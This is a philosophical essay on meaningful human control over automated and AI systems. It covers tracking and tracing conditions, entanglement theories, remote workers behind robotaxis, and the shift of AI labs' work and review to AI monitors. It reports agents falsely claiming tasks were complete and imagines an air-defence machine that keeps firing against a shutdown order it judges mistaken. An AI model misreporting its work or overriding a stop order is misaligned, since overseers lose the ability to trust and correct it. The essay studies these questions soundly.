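Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons belong to humans, who might be operators, designers or legislators. Which reasons count depends on the norms for the case. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic law even if its owner interprets that law differently. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) adds a scale of reasons that runs from proximal to distal. A driver may want the car to steer right to leave the motorway, and may want to leave the motorway to get home safely. The car could make the turn perfectly but drive in a way that defeats the larger plan.

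The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp (2022) found an ambiguity that the scale doesn't remove. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of the action. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one. He argues that tracking must be about normative reasons, because guidance control is about them too. An addict acts on motivating reasons, namely a craving and the belief that the drug will satisfy it, but can't respond to the good reasons to stop.

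This creates a difficulty about responsibility. According to classical utilitarianism and many related theories, moral reasons are agent-neutral, so any reason for the operator is equally a reason for the designer. If so, no set of reasons belongs specifically to the operator, and we can't determine who is responsible for a machine from the reasons it tracks. Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses. Defenders can deny that reasons are agent-neutral, which means rejecting some popular moral theories. They can return to motivating reasons, but then they can no longer use theories of individual responsibility to support their view. Or they can use tracing alone to determine who is responsible, which he prefers.

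*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) offers another solution, based on people's roles. For example, the head of a research group has reasons to keep unpublished work confidential and to make time for her students. Perhaps anybody would share the considerations behind these reasons, but the reasons bind her as a member of her institution and as her students' supervisor, so a machine that tracks them tracks her reasons. Baum and colleagues accept that this limits their account to cases where somebody has such a role.

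Their proposal helps with responsibility but leaves a problem about control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who carries out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war. They say the weapon satisfies the tracking condition because it serves the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are wrong. If tracking is about normative reasons, the weapon probably doesn't satisfy the condition, because there was no good reason for the attack. Yet the commander clearly controls the weapon. Normative reasons may be the right ones for deciding whether someone can act responsibly, but what people actually want also has to count when deciding who sets a machine's goals.

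Sometimes good reasons don't settle what to do, no matter whose they are. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that this challenges both conditions. Suppose one job applicant has more experience, another has more imagination, and neither is better overall. If software recommends the first, it can't have based its choice on the balance of reasons, because the balance didn't favour either applicant. A manager who has to justify following the recommendation may have no reason for preferring this applicant except that the software did. A defender of the conditions could require the software to report such ties and leave the choice to a person, but the software would first have to recognise them.

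### Outcomes nobody chose and reasons that machines helped to form

Soltanzadeh objects that tracing suits people and machines that function independently, but when an action or decision emerges from their interaction, nobody can trace the outcome back to an individual person or machine. Suppose the air-defence software learns from the operator's corrections, and the operator gradually learns to trust its labels. After a year, the two treat a certain kind of civilian aircraft as hostile. Neither the operator nor the engineers chose this or could have produced it alone.

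But tracing doesn't require that one person produced the outcome. The drunk driver's crash also emerges from an interaction between alcohol, a car and a wet road, and it still traces to somebody who knew the danger. If an officer knew that the software learned from corrections and had the job of checking its labels every month, the mistake traces to that officer. If nobody was in a position to know, the battery fails the condition and wasn't under meaningful human control. Soltanzadeh has described a way for systems to fail the test, but this doesn't show that the test is incoherent. If such failures were common and impossible to prevent, they would support the charge that control is unattainable, at least for machines that keep learning in use.

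Kuilman (2025) suggests in a Delft dissertation, *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, that the reply may depend too heavily on what people know. Kuilman argues that conditions about who caused or understood what a system did can't account for "unknown unknowns", the dangers that designers don't know they are missing, and would add normative conditions about who ought to answer for the system. These might fill a gap in responsibility, but they wouldn't give anyone more control over the danger, since making an officer answerable for a fault that nobody could have found doesn't prevent it.

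Soltanzadeh makes the related objection that tracking treats machines as mere tools and reasoning as something people do alone. In practice, people gather information, evaluate it and form intentions with the help of technology. The commander's reason for firing, that a hostile missile is coming, comes from the software. If the weapon then responds to that reason, the machine may be tracking its own output through the commander.

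The accusation about tools seems unfair to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who make the machine part of the mechanism from the start. They can also answer the worry about circularity when the machine supplies a factual belief. On their account, a system has to track the facts as well as people's reasons, so it fails if the label is false and nothing in the mechanism would detect this, however faithfully the weapon obeys the commander.

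This answer doesn't work when the machine influences values. Facts about the sky can't show whether a commander who, after years of advice from the software, has become more willing to risk civilian lives still has reasons of their own. Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition would help, since it excludes brainwashing and strong manipulation. But the tracing condition turns ownership into a requirement that somebody understand the system and accept responsibility for it, and a manipulated person could do both. Defenders would have to apply the original condition to the people as well, and ask whether each came to their reasons through a process they could recognise as their own.

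### A machine that cannot be stopped

Suppose a machine runs a city's air defences and tracks every relevant human reason perfectly, but has no off switch. Its designers understand it and accept responsibility for it. Is the machine under human control?

Some defenders seem committed to the view that people can control a system without directly steering it. According to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, people can be in control by "merely having those systems reliably aligned to their (moral) reasons". Santoni de Sio and colleagues likewise hold that responsibility can remain even when no operator directly steers the system.

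Whether they are right depends on Veluwenkamp's distinction. If the machine tracks what people want, it will stop when they want it to. It has no switch, but telling it to stop works just as well. If it tracks normative reasons, it will stop only when there is good reason to. If the city council believes a false rumour that the system is about to fire on an airliner and orders a shutdown, the machine will rightly carry on. The city is safer as a result, but the council has lost control, just as a passenger has when the chauffeur refuses to stop, even if the chauffeur is right that stopping would be dangerous.

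People might still want a switch to protect against mistakes, since nobody could verify that tracking was perfect in every future situation. This is a good reason in practice, but it doesn't explain the council's loss, because in that case the machine made no mistake. The council lacks authority, and would lack it however good the machine's judgement was.

Defenders can accommodate this, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present tracking and tracing only as necessary conditions. The power to stop the machine could be a third. Roff and Moyes already include a capacity for timely intervention, although they would allow another system or process to intervene. But the third condition shouldn't be absolute. Nobody can recall the crew's interceptor after launch, and few would say that the commander who chose its target therefore had no control over it. Its flight is short and it can do only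 one thing. The power to stop a machine matters more the longer it runs and the more it can do, because people then have more time to change their minds about a wider range of actions.

### From conditions to designs

Engineers can't directly build "responsiveness to human moral reasons", so *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) translates the two conditions into four properties that a design team could work on. It applies these properties to two imagined products, a car that drives itself under supervision and software that scores job applicants from video interviews.

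- A moral operating domain. Designers define the situations that the system can handle and also those in which it ought to operate. A hammer can serve as a weapon but shouldn't. For the hiring software, they would have to consider the employer's wish to reduce discrimination as well as applicants' wish to decide how they present themselves.
- Compatible representations. People and software need matching models of the task and of each other's limits. It is dangerous if the driver thinks the car is in charge while the car's software treats the driver as in charge.
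- Ability, authority and responsibility in proportion. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A car that warns its driver at the last second breaks this rule, and so does a company whose manager has the final say on hiring but merely signs off the software's list.
- Links between human decisions and machine actions. People who make morally important decisions about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for them, and investigators should be able to work back from any outcome to the decisions behind it.

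The third property explains the four-second commander's problem better than the word "meaningful" does, because the commander has full authority over the launch but almost no ability to judge it. The first property is the hardest to engineer. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect the boundaries of the moral domain to stay blurred, because people disagree about morality and nobody can quantify much of it. They conclude that people have to decide when a system should depart from its domain, and whether to use it at all. They developed the properties by brainstorming across disciplines, so the list still needs testing against real products.

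Since 2025, researchers have applied the two conditions in new fields. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) bases guidelines for routine driving on tracking rather than on a fixed set of ethical rules. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts both conditions to scientists who rely on machine learning. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) applies them to teams of people and robot swarms in emergencies. These teams would have to separate moral tasks for humans from technical tasks for machines. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) reports an experiment comparing two ways of sharing control with a partially automated car, using both drivers' behaviour and their sense of control. Both measures are needed because drivers can feel in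 control even when the car is not responding to them.

The biggest change is that AI agents now carry out long tasks in many small steps that nobody approves. Baum and colleagues imagine that the head of the research group has an agent to answer her messages and arrange her meetings. Approving every message would defeat the purpose of having the agent. It may have a good reason each time it declines a meeting, such as a full diary, but by the end of the week it may have turned away mostly students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The agent would then have tracked her proximal reasons but not her commitment to teaching.

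Their remedy is a "normative agenda" that she writes in advance. In it she states what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which values it should weigh when no rule applies, and when it must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards she examines the pattern of its actions and revises the agenda. She may discover from the agent's record that she cares more about her students' access to her than she had written down. The machine then helps to form her reasons, as Soltanzadeh says machines do, by showing her the results of her instructions, but she decides what to change.

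For this to work, the agenda must preserve reasons and exceptions instead of reducing them to a closed list of rules. She must be able to check the agent's record against it, and her revisions must reliably change what the agent does. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that current agents may not meet these demands. They cite a test by Shapira and colleagues that found eleven kinds of failure, including agents that reported a task as complete when it wasn't. The whole method relies on inspection, which a false report defeats. Where high-risk agents can't meet the standard, Baum and colleagues would postpone using them rather than lower it.

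## Agency shared between people and machines

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the radar as part of the mechanism by which an air-defence crew decides, but they still look within it for a particular person who understands the system and answers for it. Several philosophers and social scientists doubt that anyone can pick out the human part of a joint action. The entanglement premise comes from the theories of these scholars, who differ a good deal in how much they claim.

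### Three strengths of entanglement

Someone who says that an operator and a radar are entangled might mean any of the following:

- Mutual influence: the software's labels change what the operator believes, and the operator's corrections change the labels.
- Indivisible contributions: when the crew shoots down a missile, there is no correct answer to how much of this the people did and how much the equipment did.
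- No separate agents: only the operator and the radar together can act, and neither is an agent apart from the other.

A critic who shows that people and machines influence each other has not yet shown that their contributions are indivisible. Two rival shopkeepers influence each other's prices, but each does a separate share of the selling. Even indivisible contributions can come from separate agents. Nobody can divide the work of two people carrying a sofa upstairs into shares, yet each remains an agent who could put the sofa down. Mutual influence alone doesn't threaten control either, because a thermostat and a boiler influence each other and the thermostat still controls the boiler.

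### Speed bumps, scans and notebooks

The sociologist Bruno Latour wanted other sociologists to stop treating objects as a backdrop to human affairs. He counted a thing as an actor if someone else's action goes differently with it than without it. A speed bump is an actor in this sense because drivers slow down for it. Latour thought that things can allow, encourage, suggest or block an action as well as determine it, and that sociologists should find out which. He didn't claim that speed bumps determine how people drive, or that people and things are alike.

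To make this point, Latour only needs to show that the speed bump influences driving. His test is hard to reconcile with the stronger claims, because a researcher who compares driving with and without the bump is separating its effect from everything else.

Latour also explained why people rely so heavily on things. Shirley Strum, who studied baboons, found that they had to keep maintaining their social order by grooming and trading favours, because they had nothing else to bargain with. People can make an arrangement last by building it into an object that works without their constant attention, as a lock keeps visitors out while the owner is asleep. On this account, things are a large part of how some people hold power over others, which gives little reason to think that things take people's power away. But Latour warned against assuming that makers fully control their tools, because an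 action can change when it is carried out through them.

The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek often uses the example of ultrasound in pregnancy. A scan can measure a fold at the back of the fetus's neck, from which doctors estimate the risk of Down's syndrome. Expectant parents then have to decide whether to have further tests, and perhaps whether to end the pregnancy. Verbeek concludes that agency is always a product of the association between humans and technology, never purely one or the other. The example supports only the weaker claim that the scan creates a decision the parents wouldn't otherwise have faced and leads them to see it as a matter of risk. Two couples with the same measurement can still decide differently.

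In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a tool can be part of a person's mind. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and sets off. Inga, whose memory is good, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his behaviour as Inga's memory guides hers. They list four features that make the notebook part of his mind: he always has it with him, he can consult it easily, he trusts it automatically, and he consciously accepted each entry in the past. They are unsure whether the last is necessary.

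For Clark and Chalmers, Otto and his notebook must be closely coupled, but Otto can still be an agent. On their view, he is an agent who includes the notebook, and he controls where he walks.

Automatic trust poses a problem for human control. A commander who believes every radar label without a second thought comes closer to having the radar as part of their mind, but this also describes automation bias. Otto's trust in his notebook is safer because he wrote the entries himself. The radar software produces new labels every minute, and nobody in the crew has checked most of them.

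### Relations before things

The physicist and feminist theorist Karen Barad made a much stronger claim in a 2003 essay that starts from Niels Bohr's interpretation of quantum physics. Light that passes through two narrow slits forms a pattern typical of waves, but the pattern disappears if physicists alter the apparatus to find out which slit each particle of light goes through. Bohr concluded that physicists only ever describe light together with a particular apparatus.

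Barad turns this from a claim about what people can describe into a claim about what exists. In Barad's account, the basic units of the world are relations, and separate things with definite boundaries emerge only within them. Barad replaces "interaction" with "intra-action" because "interaction" suggests that two things existed before they met. Agency is then "an enactment, not something that someone or something has".

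On this view, the operator and the radar never existed as separate things before they interacted. This is partly true, since nobody can be a radar operator without a radar. But the person who does the job goes home after the shift and continues to make decisions. In the interview *Intra-actions*, Barad explains that individuals "do not not exist" but aren't determinate individually. At home, the operator would belong to other relations, with a family, a kitchen and a telephone. If so, the claim is that people always act within some relation, which defenders of human control can accept. A critic needs to show that the operator isn't an agent apart from this particular machine.

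The step from physics to human intentions is doubtful too. Barad denies drawing an analogy and argues that nothing in Bohr's reasoning confines it to laboratories. But an experiment with light is weak evidence about whether a commander already wanted to protect the city before looking at the screen.

If Barad's account rules out controllers, it also rules out carpenters controlling hammers and riders controlling horses, and it can't explain the difference between a battery that people can switch off and one that they can't. Barad's "agential cut" avoids this problem by separating a phenomenon locally into a cause and an effect marked by that cause, as happens in a measurement. But anyone who allows such cuts can make one between the commander's order and the launch. Barad also writes of a "responsibility to intervene in the world's becoming", which makes little sense if nobody's intervention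 makes a difference.

### An engineer, a surgeon and a gambler

Barad's ideas reached the study of machines largely through the anthropologist Lucy Suchman. In her talk *Feminist Research at the Digital/Material Boundary*, Suchman (2016) adopts Barad's later definition, that to be entangled is "to lack an independent, self-contained existence", and describes several people at work with machines.

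Andrea, a civil engineer, was designing a highway interchange beside a new bridge in the San Francisco Bay Area. Her design program let her do things she couldn't have done otherwise, but she had also walked the site, read the reports and sat through meetings with residents. Surgeons who operate through a robot across the room told the researcher Rachel Prentice that they felt closer to the patient's body, and one imagined himself inside the shoulder he was repairing. Compulsive gamblers in Las Vegas told another researcher, Natasha Schüll, that they played to keep playing, not to win. Their machines adjusted to their pace, and designers kept looking for ways to make each bet faster and easier.

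All three are closely coupled to a machine. The engineer and, apparently, the surgeon use it to do more of what they set out to do, while the gambler has trouble stopping. As with the rider and the bolting horse, closeness doesn't determine who has control. It seems to matter more that Andrea could compare the drawing with a place she knew, and that nobody had designed her program to keep her using it.

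Suchman's work on weapons doesn't depend on denying that there are separate agents either. In *Human–machine autonomies*, Weber and Suchman (2016) aim to strengthen the case against automating weapons. Their introduction, quoted at length in Geographical Imaginations' *Crossing the line*, treats agency and autonomy as effects of particular arrangements of people and machines. Yet they ask readers to attend both to "the inseparability of human-machine agencies" in war and to the need to delineate human agency and responsibility in law, politics and ethics. Delineating human agency requires being able to distinguish it from machine agency, even if the two are inseparable.

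Suchman's argument to delegates at the UN weapons talks in 2016 depended on a difference between people and machines. As she recalls in *Il/legal War* (Suchman, 2025), she argued that the laws of war require combatants to distinguish civilians from legitimate targets. This takes judgement about the particular situation, and nobody has a definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into a recognition algorithm. In a note, she quotes the geographer Louise Amoore, who calls the human in the loop "an impossible subject". Suchman still wants people to have control, but she wants to widen it from the operation of weapons to whether citizens can hold a government to account for going to war at all, such as for the United States' invasion of Iraq in 2003.

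Suchman and Thimm (2024) make a related claim in the title of their article, that no machine acts outside its relations with humans. This dependence may be lopsided, since people acted long before intelligent machines existed.

### Armies and clinics

The political scientist Ingvild Bode applies these theories to armed forces that use AI to find and select targets. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), she prefers the term "human agency", meaning the capacity to make choices and act, to "human control". She thinks "control" suggests something one person exercises in one direction at the last moment. Military planners often assign tasks by listing what people and machines each do best, and she criticises this for treating those strengths as fixed. A person who must watch a machine all day develops new weaknesses, such as wandering attention. She argues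 that agency is "distributed" because it emerges from the interaction between people and machines, and nobody can understand it by studying them separately.

Bode then places military practices on a spectrum, by whether they leave more room for human or machine agency. A program that only organises data would presumably sit nearer the human end than one that recommends a course of action. This is sensible, but placing a practice on the spectrum requires telling human and machine agency apart, so she can't hold that they are indistinguishable. Her argument needs the claims that people and machines influence each other and that together they behave differently from what their separate abilities would suggest. In an earlier book, Bode and Huelss wrote of a "drastically distributed agency" whose decisive parts would probably be inaccessible to human reasoning. If that turned out to be true, it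 would threaten control because people couldn't follow what was happening. Sharing a decision among many parties wouldn't be enough to cause this, since a committee can spread a decision just as widely and keep minutes of how it was made.

Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, defend indivisibility more directly, with a case from child psychiatry. A boy named Noah learned to wash his hands during the pandemic, and over several years this became a compulsion. His therapists offer him a wristband that measures his skin conductance and heart rate and gently signals when his stress rises, so that he can use the techniques he has learned before the urge takes over. His washing has become automatic, and the device is supposed to help him choose again. Kropp and Renner call the result "co-agency", which they describe as "indivisible yet organized".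 If Noah gets better, it would be hard to say how much he, the therapists and the wristband each contributed.

But they concede that people can deliberately change technology, which can't change itself, and that an AI system never authorises its own use. The first concession is shaky even in their own example, because they allow that the wristband may adjust its own thresholds as it learns. The second is more useful to defenders of human control. Noah's mother wants him to join the trial and his father worries that he will become dependent on the device, but together with the therapists they can decide whether he wears it without knowing anyone's share in his recovery.

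### Ninety threats

An invented example with numbers shows what indivisible contributions do and don't imply. Suppose that 100 missiles are heading for a city. The operator could stop a few by eye with a hand-aimed gun, and the machine could stop some by itself, but they do far better together:

| Who defends the city | Missiles stopped |
|---|---|
| The operator alone | 10 |
| The machine alone | 30 |
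| Both together | 90 |

The separate results of the operator and the machine add up to 40. The other 50 successes happen only when the two work together, so they can't be credited to either alone. Perhaps the machine spots missiles early and the operator weeds out false alarms that would have wasted interceptors.

The biologist Richard Lewontin described the same difficulty in 1974, when he criticised attempts to divide a trait between genes and environment. He pointed out that if two men each lay bricks, we can compare their contributions to the wall by counting the bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. When causes interact like this, the effect of one depends on the state of the other. Adding the operator is worth 10 missiles without a machine and 60 with one. Two ministries could therefore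 both measure the operator's contribution correctly and get very different results, if one studied only batteries with machines and the other only batteries without machines.

The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes how much each cause contributed from what difference it made. The difference each made is clear here. Without the operator, the total falls from 90 to 30, so the operator makes a difference of 60. Without the machine, it falls to 10, a difference of 80. These figures can't be shares of the result, because they add up to 140, which is more than the total of 90.

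Game theorists do have a way to produce shares. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed imagining that the members of a team join one at a time, in every possible order, and giving each member the average of what they add. If the operator joins first, the operator adds 10 and the machine then adds 80. If the machine joins first, it adds 30 and the operator adds 60. The shares are therefore:

- operator: (10 + 60) / 2 = 35
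- machine: (80 + 30) / 2 = 55

The two shares add up to 90, as they should. Shapley's rule treats both sides as equally necessary for the joint 50, so it gives 25 to each. This is a reasonable convention for dividing a reward, but nobody could discover by examining the wreckage that 25 of those missiles were really the operator's.

The shares don't measure control, because they don't show who could have stopped the firing. They would be 35 and 55 in a battery where the operator can cancel any launch, and also in one where the operator enters the flight plans of friendly aircraft in the morning and can't interrupt anything afterwards. Being able to divide the results easily doesn't establish control either. If the operator and the machine guarded opposite sides of the city and never affected each other, they would stop 40 missiles between them, which anyone could divide into 10 and 30, but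 the operator might still have no control over the machine.

So people can control a machine even when nobody can separate their contributions from the machine's, and being able to separate them doesn't guarantee control. But when the contributions can't be separated, testing the operators and the machines separately can mislead. An army that did this would expect this battery to stop about 40 missiles, and would be badly wrong. It could be just as wrong about whether an operator will catch the machine's mistakes, which it can learn only by testing them together.

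### Where the hybrid ends

Soltanzadeh attributes to Latour, Barad and Verbeek, among others, the thesis that only combinations of people and machines can act. He objects that the thesis requires some account of where a combination ends. Suppose that an operator isn't an agent, because only the operator and the radar together act. The operator and the radar belong to a unit that also has a commander and an interceptor, so by the same reasoning only the unit acts. The unit belongs to an army, and the army may belong to an alliance. Each step rules out the previous agent, until nobody inside the alliance does anything. A court could not use such a theory to determine who gave an unlawful order.

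Barad could reply that an apparatus has no outer boundary, and that people draw one locally, in practice. But if people can legitimately draw a boundary around the unit and treat it as an agent, it is hard to see why they can't also draw one around the commander. So unless we reject such boundaries and let the hybrid keep growing, its members can be agents too.

Soltanzadeh defines an agent as anything whose impact plays a part in the activities of the people who attribute agency to it, so machines can be agents. Under this definition, an asteroid that hits a planet outside the Milky Way is not an agent, because it makes no difference to anything people do, but a die that someone rolls to decide what to wear is one. If one doctor relies on an ultrasound image and another ignores it, the equipment is an agent in the first doctor's work but not in the second's.

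This stops the regress because agency at one level doesn't rule out agency at another. The radar is an agent because it affects what the operator notices. The radar and operator together are an agent because they affect what the commander believes. The commander, who decides to fire, is also an agent, and so is the whole unit. Agency also comes in degrees, depending on how much impact something has and through which channel, such as setting goals, sensing or design.

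"Agency as impact" is useful for finding everything that affects an outcome, but it is a poor guide to control, because something can have a large impact without controlling anything. A thunderstorm that blinds the radar for an hour may affect the night's events more than the commander does. Because it plays a part in what people do, it would be a powerful agent by Soltanzadeh's definition, but it doesn't control the battery. Similarly, a commander who follows recommendation software hasn't necessarily lost control, even if the software has more agency in Soltanzadeh's sense.

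In his own example, the first doctor considered the ultrasound image and then disregarded it, so the machine's degree of agency depended on the doctor. The worrying case is a third doctor, who has relied on the images for so long that they no longer consider disregarding one.

### Partners or instruments

Shared agency can also have a boss. Many philosophers who write about self-driving cars and military robots assume that these machines act independently. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argues that they are better understood as junior partners. He sorts agency by what an agent is able to do within some limited field:

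- A basic agent pursues a goal in a way that responds to its surroundings, like a robot that looks for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket.
- A principled agent also follows rules about how it may pursue the goal.
- A supervised agent does so under an authority who can stop it or take over.
- A responsible agent can understand criticism, and either change course or defend what it is doing.

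Nyholm thinks that machines like these can have fairly sophisticated agency, but that they exercise it in collaborations that humans initiate, supervise and manage. On his view, the car and its user act together, with the user in charge.

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, accepts that the machines are supervised agents but denies that this makes them partners. He doesn't expect current machines to have the capacities needed for acting together. An animal that a person uses for some purpose is also a supervised agent, and we are content to say that the person uses it as an instrument. Köhler proposes to treat robots the same way.

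The disagreement matters for theories of responsibility, but much less for control, since both philosophers put a human in authority. Both face the objection that this authority may be nominal. In 2016, the sensors of a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a truck, and the crash killed the man in the car. The company stated that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Calling the man a supervisor doesn't settle whether he could have prevented the crash, which depends on what he could see and how much time he had.

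### From shared agency to absent control

People can control things they do jointly with others. When two people carry a sofa on the stairs, neither could move it alone, and their contributions cannot be separated. One of them may still be in charge, calling out "left a bit" and "stop", and the sofa goes where that person wants. Soltanzadeh's conclusion that control no longer fits decisions made jointly by people and machines therefore does not follow merely from the decisions being joint.

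A critic can answer that the carrier who gives directions sees the staircase directly, while the commander's reasons to fire or hold come from the software. A commander who uses the power to stop then merely passes the software's output back to it. This is a much better argument than the argument from indivisible contributions, because it concerns what the commander would do if something went wrong.

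Defenders of human control can reply that most human judgement depends on sources that the person can't fully check. A judge who relies on witnesses doesn't simply repeat what they say, because the judge can compare their accounts, notice a contradiction and refuse to convict. On this view, the commander's control depends on having a similar check, such as a telephone line to air traffic control. Kropp and Renner come close to this view when they locate agency in the ability to recognise when people should resist automation and find an alternative. Wood (2025) draws a similar distinction in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, asking whether such systems extend or replace human will and control, and argues that people can use "will-extending" systems in a controlled way.

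An army could test whether a crew controls its battery by planting false labels on the screen during an exercise and counting how often the commander holds fire. A commander who catches most of them is both entangled with the radar and in control of the battery, while one who catches none, with the same equipment and authority, is the relay that the critic describes. If every crew failed, however much time, training and independent information it had, the critic would have strong evidence that such control is unattainable with that equipment. This would not show that such control is contradictory, since the trainers knew beforehand what a crew in control would do.

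## The human work inside autonomous machines

The air-defence crew visibly operates its battery from beside it. Many machines that companies advertise as autonomous also depend on human work, but the people who do it are in another city or finished their part months earlier. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wrote that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is. Critics of human control can use this as evidence for the entanglement premise, because if people are already at work throughout the machine, it is hard to see who is left outside to direct it.

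### A minute and three quarters per ride

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that gave over 400,000 rides a week. That adds up to 11,760 hours of work a week, so even if the assistants never paused, each ride would get only about a minute and three quarters of an assistant's time.

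That ceiling is worth calculating because the companies won't disclose how often their remote staff step in. All seven that Senator Edward Markey questioned in 2026 refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. In 2023, Kyle Vogt, then the chief executive of Waymo's rival Cruise, said that its cars received remote help 2 to 4% of the time.

Most of these workers don't drive. At Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, they can't steer, brake or accelerate, according to Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). They give advice when a truck's software requests it, for instance about an unusual road closure, and the truck follows the advice only if the software finds a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck pulls off the road by itself. Tesla does let its staff drive a car remotely, at up to 10 miles per hour, the Office of Senator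 Edward J. Markey found.

These arrangements differ from the usual picture of a human in the loop. Waymo's software determines when to consult the company's assistants, and it can reject what they suggest. The assistants don't watch the cars and wait for something to go wrong. Waymo also told the senator in its letter that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone replies. At May Mobility, another of the seven, staff approve unusual manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes, and the software then has to approve their answer.

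Still, the advice matters. A Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it wrong information. The safety engineer Philip Koopman therefore argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that the robotaxi and the remote assistant must be acceptably safe as a combined system.

### Drone crews and people who rate answers

Military drones, often called unmanned, take many people to operate. In 2011 the US Air Force needed 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours, David Cloud reported in the *Los Angeles Times*, while a mission by an F-16 fighter with a pilot on board took fewer than 100. A drone that stays up all day needs several shifts of pilots and camera operators, and analysts have to watch the hours of video it sends back. The analysts' reports can affect whether a missile strikes a house, but other people choose the mission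 and give the order.

Chatbots depend on work that people did before the product was released. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, describes how about 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked a model's answers from best to worst. The researchers used these rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, then adjusted the first model to produce answers that the second scored highly. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so their personal judgement clearly had some influence. But OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and selected applicants partly by how closely their rankings matched the researchers' own.

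In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that workers in Kenya had read and labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter to detect such material. The workers were employed by a contractor called Sama and took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour.

### Taking part without being in charge

People take part in what a machine does if their work affects its behavior, but they control that behavior only if it follows their goals. All the workers above take part, but few control anything beyond their own task.

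Suppose Waymo's 70 assistants all thought the cars should stay out of a neighbourhood at night because the noise wakes people up. They could do almost nothing about it, because their job is to answer requests. A manager could keep the whole fleet out by changing a map. Meanwhile, the passenger does none of the work but controls something important, which is where the car goes. So a person's share of the work doesn't determine how much control they have.

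The critics are right that the phrase "putting a human in the loop" misdescribes these systems. It suggests that a person is added to a finished machine, when the machine would never have worked without the people who trained, repaired and advised it. The phrase also makes it too easy for a company to present participation as control. A legislator who asked only whether humans were involved would be satisfied by a fleet of driverless cars with thousands of workers, even if none of them could stop a car.

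But other people can still control the fleet. The company sets its goals, and public officials can overrule the company. In October 2023, after a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian, California suspended the firm's driverless permits, and within days Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country. The officials had never advised a Cruise car, and they relied on the company for much of their information and on its staff to carry out the order. But they had authority over the company, which the remote workers lacked.

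Rating answers is a harder case, because the raters' preferences shape how a chatbot behaves towards all its users. If the 40 contractors had all preferred blunter answers, the model might have become blunter. The raters therefore had some collective influence over its values, and perhaps a little control if they understood that influence and agreed on how to use it. But OpenAI could replace any contractor whose rankings it disliked, so in Ashby's terms the company sets the target while the raters respond.

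### Work that moves from people to machines

Inside the companies that build AI, work is now moving from people to machines. When Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it disclosed that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. LeMagIT used the figure in its headline, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026).

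Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's research and development Claude leads, which is a better indication of who decides what to build than who writes most of the code. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leading" means the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

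By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous. Because Claude did the grading, the exact percentages deserve less weight than the change over six months, which is large enough that even considerable grading error would not erase it.

Reviewing is moving to machines too. IT之家 reports that Anthropic has an automatic monitor that checks its agents' actions before they happen, and that in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions. A second monitor flags about 100,000 records of completed work each week for a closer look, and people read about 50 of them.

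Customers behave in a similar way. Claude Code is a version of Claude that writes and runs programs on a user's computer, and it can request permission before each command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic, which was promoting an automatic replacement for the requests, takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. The approval rate alone isn't proof of that, because a careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. But 62% of users had also at some point switched off permission requests or told the program to stop asking about certain types of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off.

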